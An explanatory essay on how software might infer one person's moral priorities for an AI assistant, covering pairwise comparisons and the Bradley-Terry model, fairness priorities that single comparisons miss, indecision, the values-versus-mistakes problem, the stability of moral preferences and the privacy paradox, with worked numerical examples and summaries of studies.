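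Many of these events were small acts of help, harm, honesty or dishonesty. People who had received a good deed were more likely to do one later that day, while those who had done one were slightly less likely to do another. These effects were small, but a set of fixed weights can't account for the effect of what happened to Marta that morning.

The reports are limited because people described their own conduct and decided for themselves what was morally relevant. Someone who doesn't notice interrupting a colleague, for example, won't report it. The study is therefore better evidence of which events people see as morally relevant than of how well they behave.

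In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Daniel Yudkin and colleagues analysed about 369,000 posts and 11 million comments from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was at fault. They also surveyed a representative sample of 510 Americans to check that the findings weren't peculiar to Reddit.

The most common dilemmas concerned what people owe others because of their relationship, as when a sister expects help with a wedding. Readers condemned dishonesty most widely. Broken promises and invasions of privacy also came up. Politeness was a more prominent issue among strangers, while failures of loyalty or care were more prominent among family and friends.

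The forum's posts aren't a random sample of moral dilemmas, because people post when they are unsure or when someone has accused them. Readers also hear only one side. The forum's name refers to the person more than the act, so its verdicts probably mix judgements of character with judgements of acts, which Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier separate. Still, if relationships produce the most common dilemmas, a profile with scores only for general norms and total harm would leave out much of what users argue about.

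### When adding is good enough

Given these results, a sum of separate scores is a sensible first model for a designer. It did nearly as well as a model with all the interactions for the syphilis and aeroplane stories, and it fits the average answers to the CNI dilemmas. It is also compatible with the compromise experiments, provided that the scores have diminishing returns.

The case for using the same weights across different kinds of situation is much weaker. The sum that worked for the average failed on the torture dilemma, and the deed mattered most in the syphilis story but the consequences mattered most in the hijacking. Modelling how people judged the man who beat the cat requires separate scores for acts and character. Belief overkill is harder to correct for, because it changes the numbers before anyone adds them up.

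An additive model may fit a group's average responses without fitting any individual's. For example, if half the participants respond to consequences only when a norm forbids the act, and the other half only when a norm requires it, consequences can have the same average effect in both cases.

| Share favouring action | Forbids, benefits greater | Forbids, costs greater | Requires, benefits greater | Requires, costs greater |
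|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 60% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Second half | 40% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Everyone | 50% | 30% | 60% | 40% |

Averaged over everyone, consequences add 20 points in both situations, so a simple sum fits perfectly. But within each half of the group, consequences add 40 points in one situation and nothing in the other, and which situation that is differs between the halves.

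Telling these possibilities apart takes many answers from the same person. *To kill or not to kill* notes that researchers doubled the CNI set from 24 dilemmas to 48 to make it better suited to studying individuals. Gawronski and colleagues then estimated the longer set's reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, at 0.65 for consequences, 0.67 for norms and only 0.35 for inaction. Even 48 dilemmas would therefore give Marta's assistant a rough idea of the first two parameters and very little idea of the third.

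## Learning moral weights from repeated choices

Computer scientists who want to learn one person's moral weights usually collect many small choices instead of a few elaborate dilemmas. They use *pairwise comparisons*, questions with two options, such as which of two patients should get the only available kidney. After a few dozen answers, software looks for the weights that best reproduce them. Researchers have used this method for self-driving cars, food donations and organ transplants.

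### From choices to weights

The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to choose one option over the other. When designers build the scores from features, the model becomes:

log-odds of choosing A over B = *w*₁ × (A's first feature − B's) + *w*₂ × (A's second feature − B's) + …

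The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. If Marta chooses A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. Log-odds of zero mean that both choices are equally likely.

Suppose Marta answers 20 questions in which patient A has one more dependent child than patient B and they are otherwise alike. She picks A 15 times, so the weight of a dependent is 1.10. In another 20 questions, A has waited two years longer. She again picks A 15 times, so two years of waiting also have a weight of 1.10, or 0.55 per year.

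The two weights predict her choice in a case she hasn't seen. If A has one more dependent but B has waited three years longer, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.10 − 3 × 0.55 = −0.55. The probability that she chooses A is 1/(1 + *e*^0.55), or 37%.

Suppose Marta also answers 20 questions of this kind and picks A 12 times, or 60%. No pair of weights fits all three percentages, so the software calculates the weights that make her whole record of 60 answers most probable, which are 1.36 for a dependent and 0.38 for a year.

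| Difference between A and B | Marta chose A | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A has one more dependent | 75% | 80% |
| A has waited two years longer | 75% | 68% |
| A has one more dependent, B has waited three years longer | 60% | 55% |

Each additional dependent now counts as much as about three and a half years of waiting, instead of two. If a new patient A has two more dependents than B, but B has waited five years longer, the log-odds are 2 × 1.36 − 5 × 0.38 = 0.82, and the model predicts that Marta will choose A 69% of the time. Real surveys use more varied questions, often only once each, but the arithmetic is the same.

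The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off, while their size reflects how consistent Marta is. If both weights doubled, a dependent would still be worth three and a half years, but the 69% would rise to 84%. A designer who sees that Paolo's weight for dependents is twice Marta's can't conclude that he cares more about children, because he may just be more consistent.

The method makes four assumptions about Marta:

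- her weights are fixed, so a year of waiting counts the same in every question;
- the features add up, so a year also counts the same whatever the patient's other features are;
- she can judge each case without knowing what happens in the others;
- she can always decide.

### How people describe choosing a patient

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports online interviews in which 20 members of the American public explained their choices aloud. The interviewers told participants to imagine helping a hospital committee write its rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first discussed which features of a patient should matter, then made three pairwise comparisons between patients who differed in the years of life they would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and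 serious crimes.

The researchers tailored one comparison to each participant, so that two features the participant had called relevant favoured different patients. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study, where people had found them hard. Fourteen of the 20 participants chose patient A in one of these shared comparisons, and 12 did in the other.

Some participants described something close to the Bradley-Terry sum. One gave one patient three points and the other two, then gave dependents and years of life more weight than the other features. When the interviewers offered five descriptions of how people decide, most participants said the closest to their own approach was weighing the features and adding them up. They could say which features mattered more, but not how much more.

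Their explanations of particular choices were less tidy. One participant treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter because she thought a child losing a parent was already enormous suffering, and she didn't want to weigh one child against two. Half of the participants used cut-offs or similar adjustments. A designer can accommodate these fairly easily, for example by replacing "number of dependents" with "has dependents", but first has to find out that Marta thinks this way, which may not be true of Paolo.

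Ignoring small differences is a more serious problem. One participant looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the years were close. That sounds sensible, but it can lead in a circle. Suppose "close" means within three years:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 12 | 1 |
| Carla | 14 | 0 |

Anna and Ben are close on years, so Anna wins on dependents. Ben beats Carla for the same reason. But Carla gains four more years than Anna, which isn't close, so Carla beats Anna. A scoring model would have to score Anna above Ben, Ben above Carla and Carla above Anna, which is impossible. The Bradley-Terry model would treat at least one of these choices as a mistake, even though the participant would have followed her rule perfectly.

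Features also interacted. Two participants thought that dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. A plain sum of separate features can't reproduce this, just as it can't reproduce Marta's rule about silly pictures of close friends.

Another participant's account may show that importance depends on context, as Keswani and colleagues suggest, but it is also consistent with the formula's fixed weights. He said that he put more weight on the waiting list in one comparison because the patients were more alike in other respects. A fixed weight would produce the same experience, since even a small consideration decides the choice when everything else is equal.

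People also gave different reasons for caring about the same feature. Some cared about time on the waiting list because it indicated urgency, others because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and others because they wanted to respect the order of the queue. Two people who gave waiting time the same weight could therefore disagree if dialysis became painless. Several people relied on the interviewers' information that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and counted waiting time only when it reached that range.

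The assumption of fixed weights did badly even within a single conversation, since four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered.

None of this shows that a weighted sum would predict these people's choices badly. Three choices per person are far too few to test that, and a sum did nearly as well as more complicated models in the syphilis and hijacking stories. Participants may also have made their reasoning sound more orderly than it was. The interviews are better evidence that the weights don't describe how people decide, which matters if the assistant is going to show Marta her weights and ask whether she recognises herself. Keswani and colleagues recommend models that combine rules with sums and differ in form from person to person, and they suggest supplementing surveys with short interviews.

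### Wanting one man and one woman

Even a participant who added up fixed weights perfectly might care about something that doesn't appear in any single comparison. Flanigan and Si examine this possibility mathematically in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (July 2026). *Internal pluralism* means that one person holds several authoritative priorities that can conflict, with no settled way to trade them off. In their model, each priority ranks whole *decision rules*, which specify what to do in every case. Two examples of priorities are "save as many people as possible" and "don't let the same group lose every time."

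Suppose a hospital has two kidneys to allocate. In each of two cases, a man and a woman need the kidney, and they are alike in age, health and waiting time. Marta wants one man and one woman helped. Four decision rules are possible:

| First kidney | Second kidney | Value to Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | 0 |
| Man | Woman | 1 |
| Woman | Man | 1 |
| Woman | Woman | 0 |

The software shows Marta only the first case and asks who should get the kidney. Choosing the woman is better by 1 if the second kidney is going to a man, and choosing the man is better by 1 if it is going to a woman. Marta doesn't know which, so the two possibilities cancel and she has no reason to prefer either patient. The second case is a tie for the same reason.

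If she has to answer, she may as well choose at random. After enough questions, the fitted weight for gender will be close to zero, so the profile will record that gender doesn't matter to her. An assistant that followed the profile and picked between the patients at random would help two people of the same sex half the time, which is the result she wanted to avoid.

A minor second priority makes things worse. Suppose Marta gives balance 90% of the weight and waiting time 10%, and both men have waited a month longer than the women. Her answers now favour the man in each case, since waiting time is her only reason to prefer one patient over the other. The software therefore gives both kidneys to men. If waiting time is scored as the share of kidneys that go to the patient who waited longer, this allocation scores 1 on waiting time and 0 on balance, so its total value to Marta is only 0.1.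 Giving one kidney to a man and one to a woman would have scored 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95.

Flanigan and Si call a priority *inseparable* when the option it favours in one case can change depending on what happens in other cases, and *perfectly* inseparable when the reasons on each side cancel exactly, as they do here. They prove that no number of single comparisons can reveal the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority. A person who cares nothing about balance could give the same answers as someone who cares about little else.

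If the reasons don't quite cancel, the software gets a signal but produces a wrong estimate from it. Suppose Marta wants women to receive 60% of the kidneys, and each rule loses points equal to the square of the gap between that target and the actual share. Giving both kidneys to women loses 0.16 points (0.4²), giving one to each sex loses 0.01, and giving both to men loses 0.36. In the first case, choosing the woman gains 0.35 points if the other kidney goes to a man and loses 0.15 if it goes to a woman. The average gain is 0.10, so Marta leans towards the woman, as she does in the second case. A model fitted to these answers gives every kidney to a woman, although Marta wanted only a slight tilt towards women.

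Much of what people ordinarily call fairness consists of such priorities. Flanigan and Si show that looking after whoever is worst off, and treating people alike when they differ only in a protected characteristic, can both be perfectly inseparable.

The proof depends on Marta giving equal weight to every possible pattern of decisions in the cases she can't see. A real person who has just given a kidney to a man may well pick the woman next. Her answers then depend on the order of the questions, and a standard model will treat the alternation as noise. Or she may believe that hospitals usually favour men and always choose the woman to compensate.

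Showing Marta both cases together would solve the problem, because she would choose one man and one woman, but this doesn't work with a thousand cases. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words and then using comparisons only to estimate the weights. Someone still has to translate "be fair to women" into a formula, and the 60% example shows how much the result depends on that formula. Even if the software knew that a perfectly inseparable priority existed, it would need a different kind of question to estimate its weight.

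### When a person can't decide

The same model drops the assumption that people can always answer. It adds up the reasons for each option separately, then compares the two totals. Their sum measures how much is at stake for the person, and their difference measures how clearly the reasons favour one option. If too little is at stake, she is *indifferent*. If a lot is at stake but the difference is small relative to the sum, she is in *conflict*. Otherwise she decides.

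Flanigan and Si's examples are a trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and one that will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. With invented numbers, and both thresholds at 0.25, the model works like this:

| Choice | Reasons for A | Reasons for B | Sum | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the mother (A) or 1,000 strangers (B) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict, since 0.05 is less than a quarter of 0.85 |
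| Spare the sandwich (A) or the bag (B) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Indifference, since 0.02 is below 0.25 |
| Spare five strangers (A) or one (B) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Chooses A |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the options' scores, so it treats the choices about the mother and the sandwich both as near ties. Flanigan and Si prove that their model reduces to Bradley-Terry and similar scoring models when every priority is separable and both thresholds are zero.

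Flanigan and Si reread the transcripts of the kidney interviews and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20, and in at least two of the three comparisons for eight people. They counted hedging, self-correction and going back and forth, which people also do when they think aloud, so 18 is probably too high. Keswani and colleagues had counted six who expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. One participant who did choose added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," but a record of the choice alone would not show that unease.

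Designers who allow for indecision often treat it as a tie. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose, while another group of 62 could also say "flip a coin". For each question, the researchers identified the patient who got more votes.

| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
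|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who had to choose picked the more popular patient 83% of the time. In the group that could ask for a coin flip, the figure is 77% if the flips are split evenly between the two patients and 89% if they are left out. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the 275 coin flips would have to split about 71 to 29 in favour of the more popular patient to match the 83%, whereas ties would split evenly. Many of the people who asked for a coin evidently had a leaning and didn't want to act on it.

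McElfresh and colleagues describe several possible reasons for this and turn each into a formula. In the simplest formula, "flip a coin" is a third option with a fixed score. The score for choosing A is A's value minus B's, and the score for choosing B is B's value minus A's. The probability of each answer is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each of the three scores. If the coin's score is 1, someone who values the patients equally flips 58% of the time. If she values A 2 points more than B, she flips 27% of the time and chooses A 72% of the time.

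In other versions, people may flip a coin because both patients seem like poor candidates, or because both seem so deserving that rejecting either is painful. They may also refuse to choose unless one patient is better in every respect. Someone who follows that rule would flip a coin between a heavy drinker with three children and a sober patient with none, even if she thought the children mattered far more than the drinking. Recording her answer as a tie would wrongly treat having three children as exactly offsetting heavy drinking, and the error would carry over to every other case that involved either.

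### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate the damage from forcing people to answer. They created 40 sets of weights for five features and had software learn each set from pairwise comparisons. The simulated people answered according to the Bradley-Terry model, except when they were conflicted or indifferent. In those cases, they tossed a coin, followed their single most important decisive priority, or picked the candidate most like themselves.

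| Behaviour when undecided | Average loss per decision | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of the value at stake. They are small on average, so a designer who only wants decent decisions might accept them. But the learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. An ethical profile that displayed these weights would misdescribe its owner. Most choices made for her using it would still be acceptable, but occasionally one would be very bad.

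In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided. This helped the software learn faster, because an ordinary choice shows only which option a person prefers, while indecision shows that she values the two about equally. If Marta can't choose between one more dependent and three and a half more years of waiting, the software learns from that single answer that she gives them roughly equal weight.

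When people were moderately indecisive, the software needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people had to choose and their answers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which is the best case for forced answers. The error was 0.34 when the software discarded the questions people couldn't answer. Letting people specify whether they were indifferent or in conflict made almost no difference to how quickly the software learned the weights.

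Forced answers did better only when people were extremely indecisive, and in those cases the comparison was biased in their favour because it assumed that even very torn people give well-behaved answers.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people, unlike these simulated ones, might press "can't decide" because they are tired, and that the gains could shrink if the software didn't choose each question based on the previous answers. Still, 25 questions is few enough that people will answer them. A reported conflict also helps the assistant later, by showing it the kind of decision where it should consult Marta instead of acting for her.

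### Values and mistakes

Even with better questions and a "can't decide" button, any inference from choices to values can go wrong, because a choice may reflect a mistake. For example, Marta might accept an app's terms because she misunderstands the law.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by her values and her *planner*. Her values assign a number to each act in each situation. Her planner is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including her biases, forgetfulness and bad habits. Software must infer both from her behaviour alone.

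They prove that any values at all are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose Marta always gives way to people in pain:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Relief for people in pain | Picks the act she considers best |
| The suffering of people in pain | Picks the act she considers worst, every time |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| Doing exactly what she does in each situation | Picks the act she considers best |

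All four descriptions predict the same behaviour. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes complete data on what she would do in every possible situation. The problem resembles consequentialising, in which different moral theories fit the same verdicts, but here her behaviour doesn't even settle whether she values something or its opposite.

The difference between the two descriptions matters when the assistant should do better than Marta rather than just copy her. For example, it might notice a man in pain whom she has overlooked. Under the first description it should offer him her place, but under the second it should say nothing and leave him in pain.

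The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation, and the second row looks absurdly contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, at least in the sense that a computer could use. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has a full description of Marta's values and planner can compute her behaviour from it, so the description can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
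2. "She values nothing and behaves like this" needs little more than a record of the behaviour, so it is about as simple as any description can be.
3. A realistic account of her, with her actual values and her actual biases, contains more information than that and is therefore likely to be longer.
4. Reversing the realistic account takes only two minus signs, one in front of the values and one in front of the planner. The cruel Marta who always fails is almost exactly as simple as the kind Marta who mostly succeeds.

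A preference for simplicity therefore favours the empty descriptions over the realistic one and can't distinguish the realistic one from its opposite. The argument isn't conclusive, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic description was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language has short ways of writing a minus sign.

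It is harder to choose between two plausible descriptions of Marta than to rule out the one in which she tries to be cruel and fails. In the kidney example, the fitted weight for a year of waiting was 0.38. A year may be worth 0.38 to her. It may also be worth 0.76, with Marta reacting to each year as if it were six months because she has never known anyone on dialysis. Both descriptions give a fitted weight of 0.38, so they predict the same choices.

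The right way to help her depends on which of the two descriptions is correct. When A had two more dependents and B had waited five years longer, the model's log-odds were 0.82 in favour of A. An assistant that corrected for her misjudgement would calculate 2 × 1.36 − 5 × 0.76 = −1.08 and choose B.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose according to their values apart from random noise, so it treats any systematic mistake as part of those values.

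Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires assumptions that behaviour can't supply, not that it is hopeless. They compare this to Hume's point that facts about what is don't settle what ought to be. The assumptions can be modest. Assuming that people usually choose what they think is better rules out the readings in which Marta is cruel or values nothing. People constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, which suggests that they already share such assumptions. Researchers have also inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. This works as long as the designer has guessed the right biases, and a designer who has never thought about how dialysis feels won't include Marta's bias.

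Other kinds of evidence can narrow the range further. In interviews, Keswani and colleagues found reasons that the choices didn't reveal, and Flanigan and Si propose starting from priorities that people state for themselves. But talking is behaviour too, and someone could still defend the cruel interpretation of Marta by saying that she lies about everything. Ruling that out also requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say, which seems hard to avoid in daily life.

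For the waiting list, the designer could test whether Marta misjudges what a year on dialysis is like. The software could explain that five years of dialysis means several long sessions a week, then repeat some of the comparisons. If her weight for a year stays near 0.38, she probably hadn't misjudged it. If it moves towards 0.76 and she says she hadn't realised how much dialysis involves, the assistant has good reason to use the higher number and give the kidney to B.

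## Checking an inferred model against what the person says

Before the assistant acts on its full set of weights for Marta, in the queue or at the next cookie notice, someone should check whether those weights are right. There are several ways to do this, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Check | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices the software hasn't seen | The model has found a pattern in how she answers this kind of question | Why she answers that way, and whether she acts that way elsewhere |
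| Compare the fitted weights with the ones she reports | Her choices fit her own view of her priorities | Whether both are mistaken in the same way |
| Predict what she does in a different setting | The pattern isn't peculiar to the questionnaire | Whether she approves of what she does |
| Explain the model to her and ask if she agrees | She is willing to have it describe her | Whether she would have agreed just as readily to someone else's |

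A bad result is also hard to interpret, because each check compares the model with something Marta says or does. If that varies from day to day, even a perfect model will sometimes fail. It makes sense to measure that variation before concluding that the model is wrong.

### How often people agree with themselves

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to five sessions, a few days apart. Each session had 60 pairwise comparisons between patients described by eight features, such as dependents, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order each time to make them harder to recognise. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

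On average, these people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when their fitted weights favoured the two patients almost equally, and people who relied on more features changed more. Slower answers went with slightly less stability, so haste is not an obvious explanation.

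In an earlier study with fewer people and more sessions, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two surveys of up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 people in one and 52 in the other. In the larger survey, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in three easy cases, but only 86% to 88% of the time in three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six cases. When asked to confirm each choice, people went back less than 2% of the time, which means few of the changes can have been slips they noticed. People took a median of 8 seconds to give an answer that differed from their usual one, compared with 6 for the rest.

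Both studies measure *response stability*, the share of repeated presentations of a case in which a person gives their most frequent answer. With two options, it can't fall below 50%. But someone who tossed a coin every time would usually score higher than that, because one patient would be chosen more often by luck. The coin-tosser's average score works out to 62% over ten presentations and 66% over six. A score of 80% on a hard case is therefore closer to chance than it would seem from the 50% minimum.

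Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger survey, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73.4%. These figures are not directly comparable, because a single session has only 60 answers and a model fitted to it is rough. When the researchers simulated someone who always applied the same rule, the single-session models still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the apparent disagreement within a person could therefore come from the fitting.

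### The ceiling on accuracy

How consistently a person answers limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. Suppose Marta gives her usual answer to a hard case 90% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. If the software asks her twice, she gives the usual answer both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the unusual one both times with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so her two answers agree 82% of the time.

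Software that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time, and no other fixed prediction can do better, however much the software knows about her.

| Share of usual answers (and highest possible accuracy) | How often two answers agree |
|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 70% | 58% |

A model's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate in the right-hand column. Marta repeats her answers 82% of the time, but the best possible model would predict them 90% of the time. A designer who knew only the first figure might think that a model with 86% accuracy understood her better than she understands herself, when it is four points short of the best possible result. Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by how often people repeat their own answers, as *Twin-2K-500* did to get its 87%. On that scale a perfect model of Marta would score 90/82, or 110%, so a score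 of 100% would leave room for improvement.

The ceiling is lowest for close calls, where a designer most needs good data. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these cases are the most informative about where someone draws the line, but people's answers to them are also the least stable.

### Wavering or changing one's mind

The 90% limit assumes that Marta wavers around one settled view, but she might change her view instead. Suppose she chooses the patient with children in five sessions, reads about dialysis, and in the next five sessions chooses the patient who has waited longest. Her response stability is 50%, the lowest possible, although she never wavered.

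Software could distinguish these two cases by comparing the prediction that Marta will give her most common answer with the prediction that she will repeat her last one. If she is wavering and gives one answer 90% of the time, predicting her most common answer is right 90% of the time and predicting her last answer is right 82% of the time. If she changed her mind once, halfway through, predicting her most common answer is right half the time, while predicting her last answer is right in eight of the nine sessions after the first.

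Keswani and colleagues split people at the median by how stable their answers were from session to session, and again by how stable their fitted models were. This put 147 people in the group that was stable on both measures and 153 in the group that was unstable on both. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For three of the four sessions used for training, the errors in this group also grew as more time passed. GPT-2, a small language model, showed a gap of only 5 points when trained on everyone's pooled answers, but it did worse for both groups.

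People with stable answers also came to rely more, over the sessions, on whichever feature they already considered most important. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been tired, since each session took about 22 minutes and included 60 life-and-death decisions. An assistant should probably follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues say that we can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and they call for software that also collects people's reasons.

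An assistant can easily do this by showing Marta two conflicting answers and asking which she stands by. She might say that she made a mistake on Tuesday, that she has changed her mind, or that she doesn't mind which patient gets the kidney. Boerstler and colleagues note that an indifferent person can alternate between patients while following a consistent strategy, though they add that the choice still matters to the patients.

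### The weights people report

A model that predicts Marta's choices well might still rank her priorities in a way she doesn't recognise. Keswani and colleagues had people who finished all five sessions score each feature from −3 to 3 for how strongly it had swayed them and rank the features, and gave them the option of describing their strategy in words. The researchers then measured how far each account was from the feature importances in the fitted models.

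On the scores, the gap between the inferred model and what people said was widest for those with stable answers, although one would expect them to describe themselves best. They relied on only a few features but reported more of them as relevant. The difference between groups was on the edge of statistical significance, and there was no significant difference for the ranks or the written descriptions. Still, the result suggests that software does not always describe people as they would describe themselves, even when it can easily predict their answers.

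Part of the gap may come from the scale. Suppose Marta's choices depend 80% on dependents and 20% on waiting time. She scores dependents at 3 and waiting time at 2, and gives each of the other six features a 1 because she would use them to break a tie. Dependents then account for 3 of her 11 points, or 27%. She knows herself well, but she can't show that one feature matters four times as much as another on a scale that stops at 3. Her ranking would still match the model exactly. This fits the earlier kidney interviews, in which people could say which features mattered more but not how much more.

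A match can also mislead. If nearly everyone thinks dependents come first, Marta's report will fit Paolo's model about as well as it fits her own. The fairer test is whether her report fits her model better than it fits other people's models.

Nor is her report a direct reading of what moved her. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour by drawing on common ideas about what would make anyone act that way. If so, Marta's stated weights partly describe a theory that she shares with her neighbours. (The EXOSOUL consistency test doesn't help here, because it compares her ratings with a designer's description and not with her other choices.)

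### The privacy paradox

Researchers have spent decades studying the privacy paradox, and the gap between people's words and their behaviour has often looked wide.

In *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001), volunteers in Berlin, mostly students, shopped online for a camera or a winter jacket. They could spend their own money, with a one-in-ten chance of a 60% discount. They first answered a questionnaire about privacy and signed a privacy statement. Under one version of the statement, their data would go to an anonymous entity for unknown uses. A sales bot called Luci then asked them up to 56 questions. Some were about the product, such as how strong a zoom they wanted, and others were personal, such as how photogenic or conceited they considered themselves. They could decline any question.

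The researchers analysed 171 shoppers and classed 30% as privacy fundamentalists. These people answered 86% of Luci's questions, only ten percentage points less than the least concerned group. In a pre-test, other people had judged about a third of the questions to be rather illegitimate. Even if the fundamentalists refused only questions from that third, they still answered more than half of those questions.

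Luci also invited shoppers to leave their home address, without giving a reason. Between 24% and 28% of the fundamentalists did so, depending on which privacy statement they had signed. In total, 13 of the 50 fundamentalists (26%) gave their address, compared with 27 of the 42 least concerned shoppers (64%). The questionnaire was therefore more informative than Spiekermann and colleagues suggest when they conclude that most participants did not live up to their stated preferences. It was a poor guide to how much people would say about jackets, but a fairly good one to whether they would give an unknown company their address. The experimenters had also told everyone that the search engine would not work properly without truthful answers, which gave even cautious people a reason to cooperate.

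*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first version 2017) reports a larger experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014, when a project offered undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin and more than 3,000 signed up. The sign-up form asked for friends' email addresses, and some students were told they would get a pizza to share. Those students were far less likely to protect their friends by entering invalid addresses. Students also had to pick a digital wallet from a list in random order, and the small effort of looking past the first options affected which one they chose, often against their stated privacy preferences. Giving them more information about the trade-offs did not make these choices less common.

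The pizza and wallet results support different conclusions. A sceptic could say that the pizza result shows how much students really value a friend's privacy, but the effect of list order can't be read that way. If a student takes the top wallet and would have taken another had it been on top, her choice reveals nothing about how she values privacy, and software that inferred her preferences from it would only be learning how someone had arranged the page. Here behaviour was at least as unreliable as what people said, although the privacy paradox is usually taken as a reason to distrust what people say.

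The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that people's behaviour doesn't contradict what they say about privacy. They act on judgements about risk in a particular context, such as whether to tell this shop about this jacket, but their statements are about how much privacy matters to them in general. Someone can value privacy highly and see little risk in one disclosure, so the paradox appears only when an observer infers from that disclosure how much the person values privacy. Solove also thinks that people cannot judge such risks well across hundreds of companies, and that the law should not rely on them to do so.

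His argument deals well with most of Luci's questions, and it agrees with contextual integrity, which also gives great weight to the recipient and the purpose. It works less well for the home addresses, since a privacy fundamentalist who gives her address to an anonymous company has done more or less what she said she objected to. It is also of limited help to a designer, because if general attitudes and particular choices are about different things, neither can confirm a model of the other.

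Later evidence suggests that attitudes do make some difference. Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar (2017) combined 166 studies in *Online Privacy Concerns and Privacy Management*. People who worried more about privacy shared slightly less and protected themselves slightly more, but their worries did not predict whether they used social networks. Inverardi and colleagues also report that standard questionnaires about privacy concern predict people's digital behaviour poorly.

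Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that people only appear to give their privacy away for free. Drawing on an online field experiment, Cofone attributes these decisions to structural uncertainty about risk. Someone in that position doesn't know the odds that a company will misuse her data, and may not even know what the possible misuses are. If this is right, Marta's tap on "accept" is closer to a guess than to a judgment of what her privacy is worth, and a model that turns it into a weight is assigning a number to a judgment she never made.

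### On paper and in the room

Part of the trouble in the privacy studies is that the statement is general and the act is specific. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) avoided this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* by giving people the same dilemma on paper and in a laboratory. In the laboratory, participants saw one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. They heard that the five would get a painful electric shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button that sent it to the single mouse. (No mouse got a shock.)

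Of the people in the room, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. Participants' answers to a set of standard dilemmas about sacrificing people did not predict who would press it, but did predict some aspects of how people experienced the decision.

Dries Bostyn and his co-authors conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied that this misunderstands the purpose of trolley dilemmas, which is to study how moral thinking works, not to forecast what anyone will do. That is a reasonable defence of the psychologists, but an ethical profile is meant to forecast behaviour, so the objection still applies to it.

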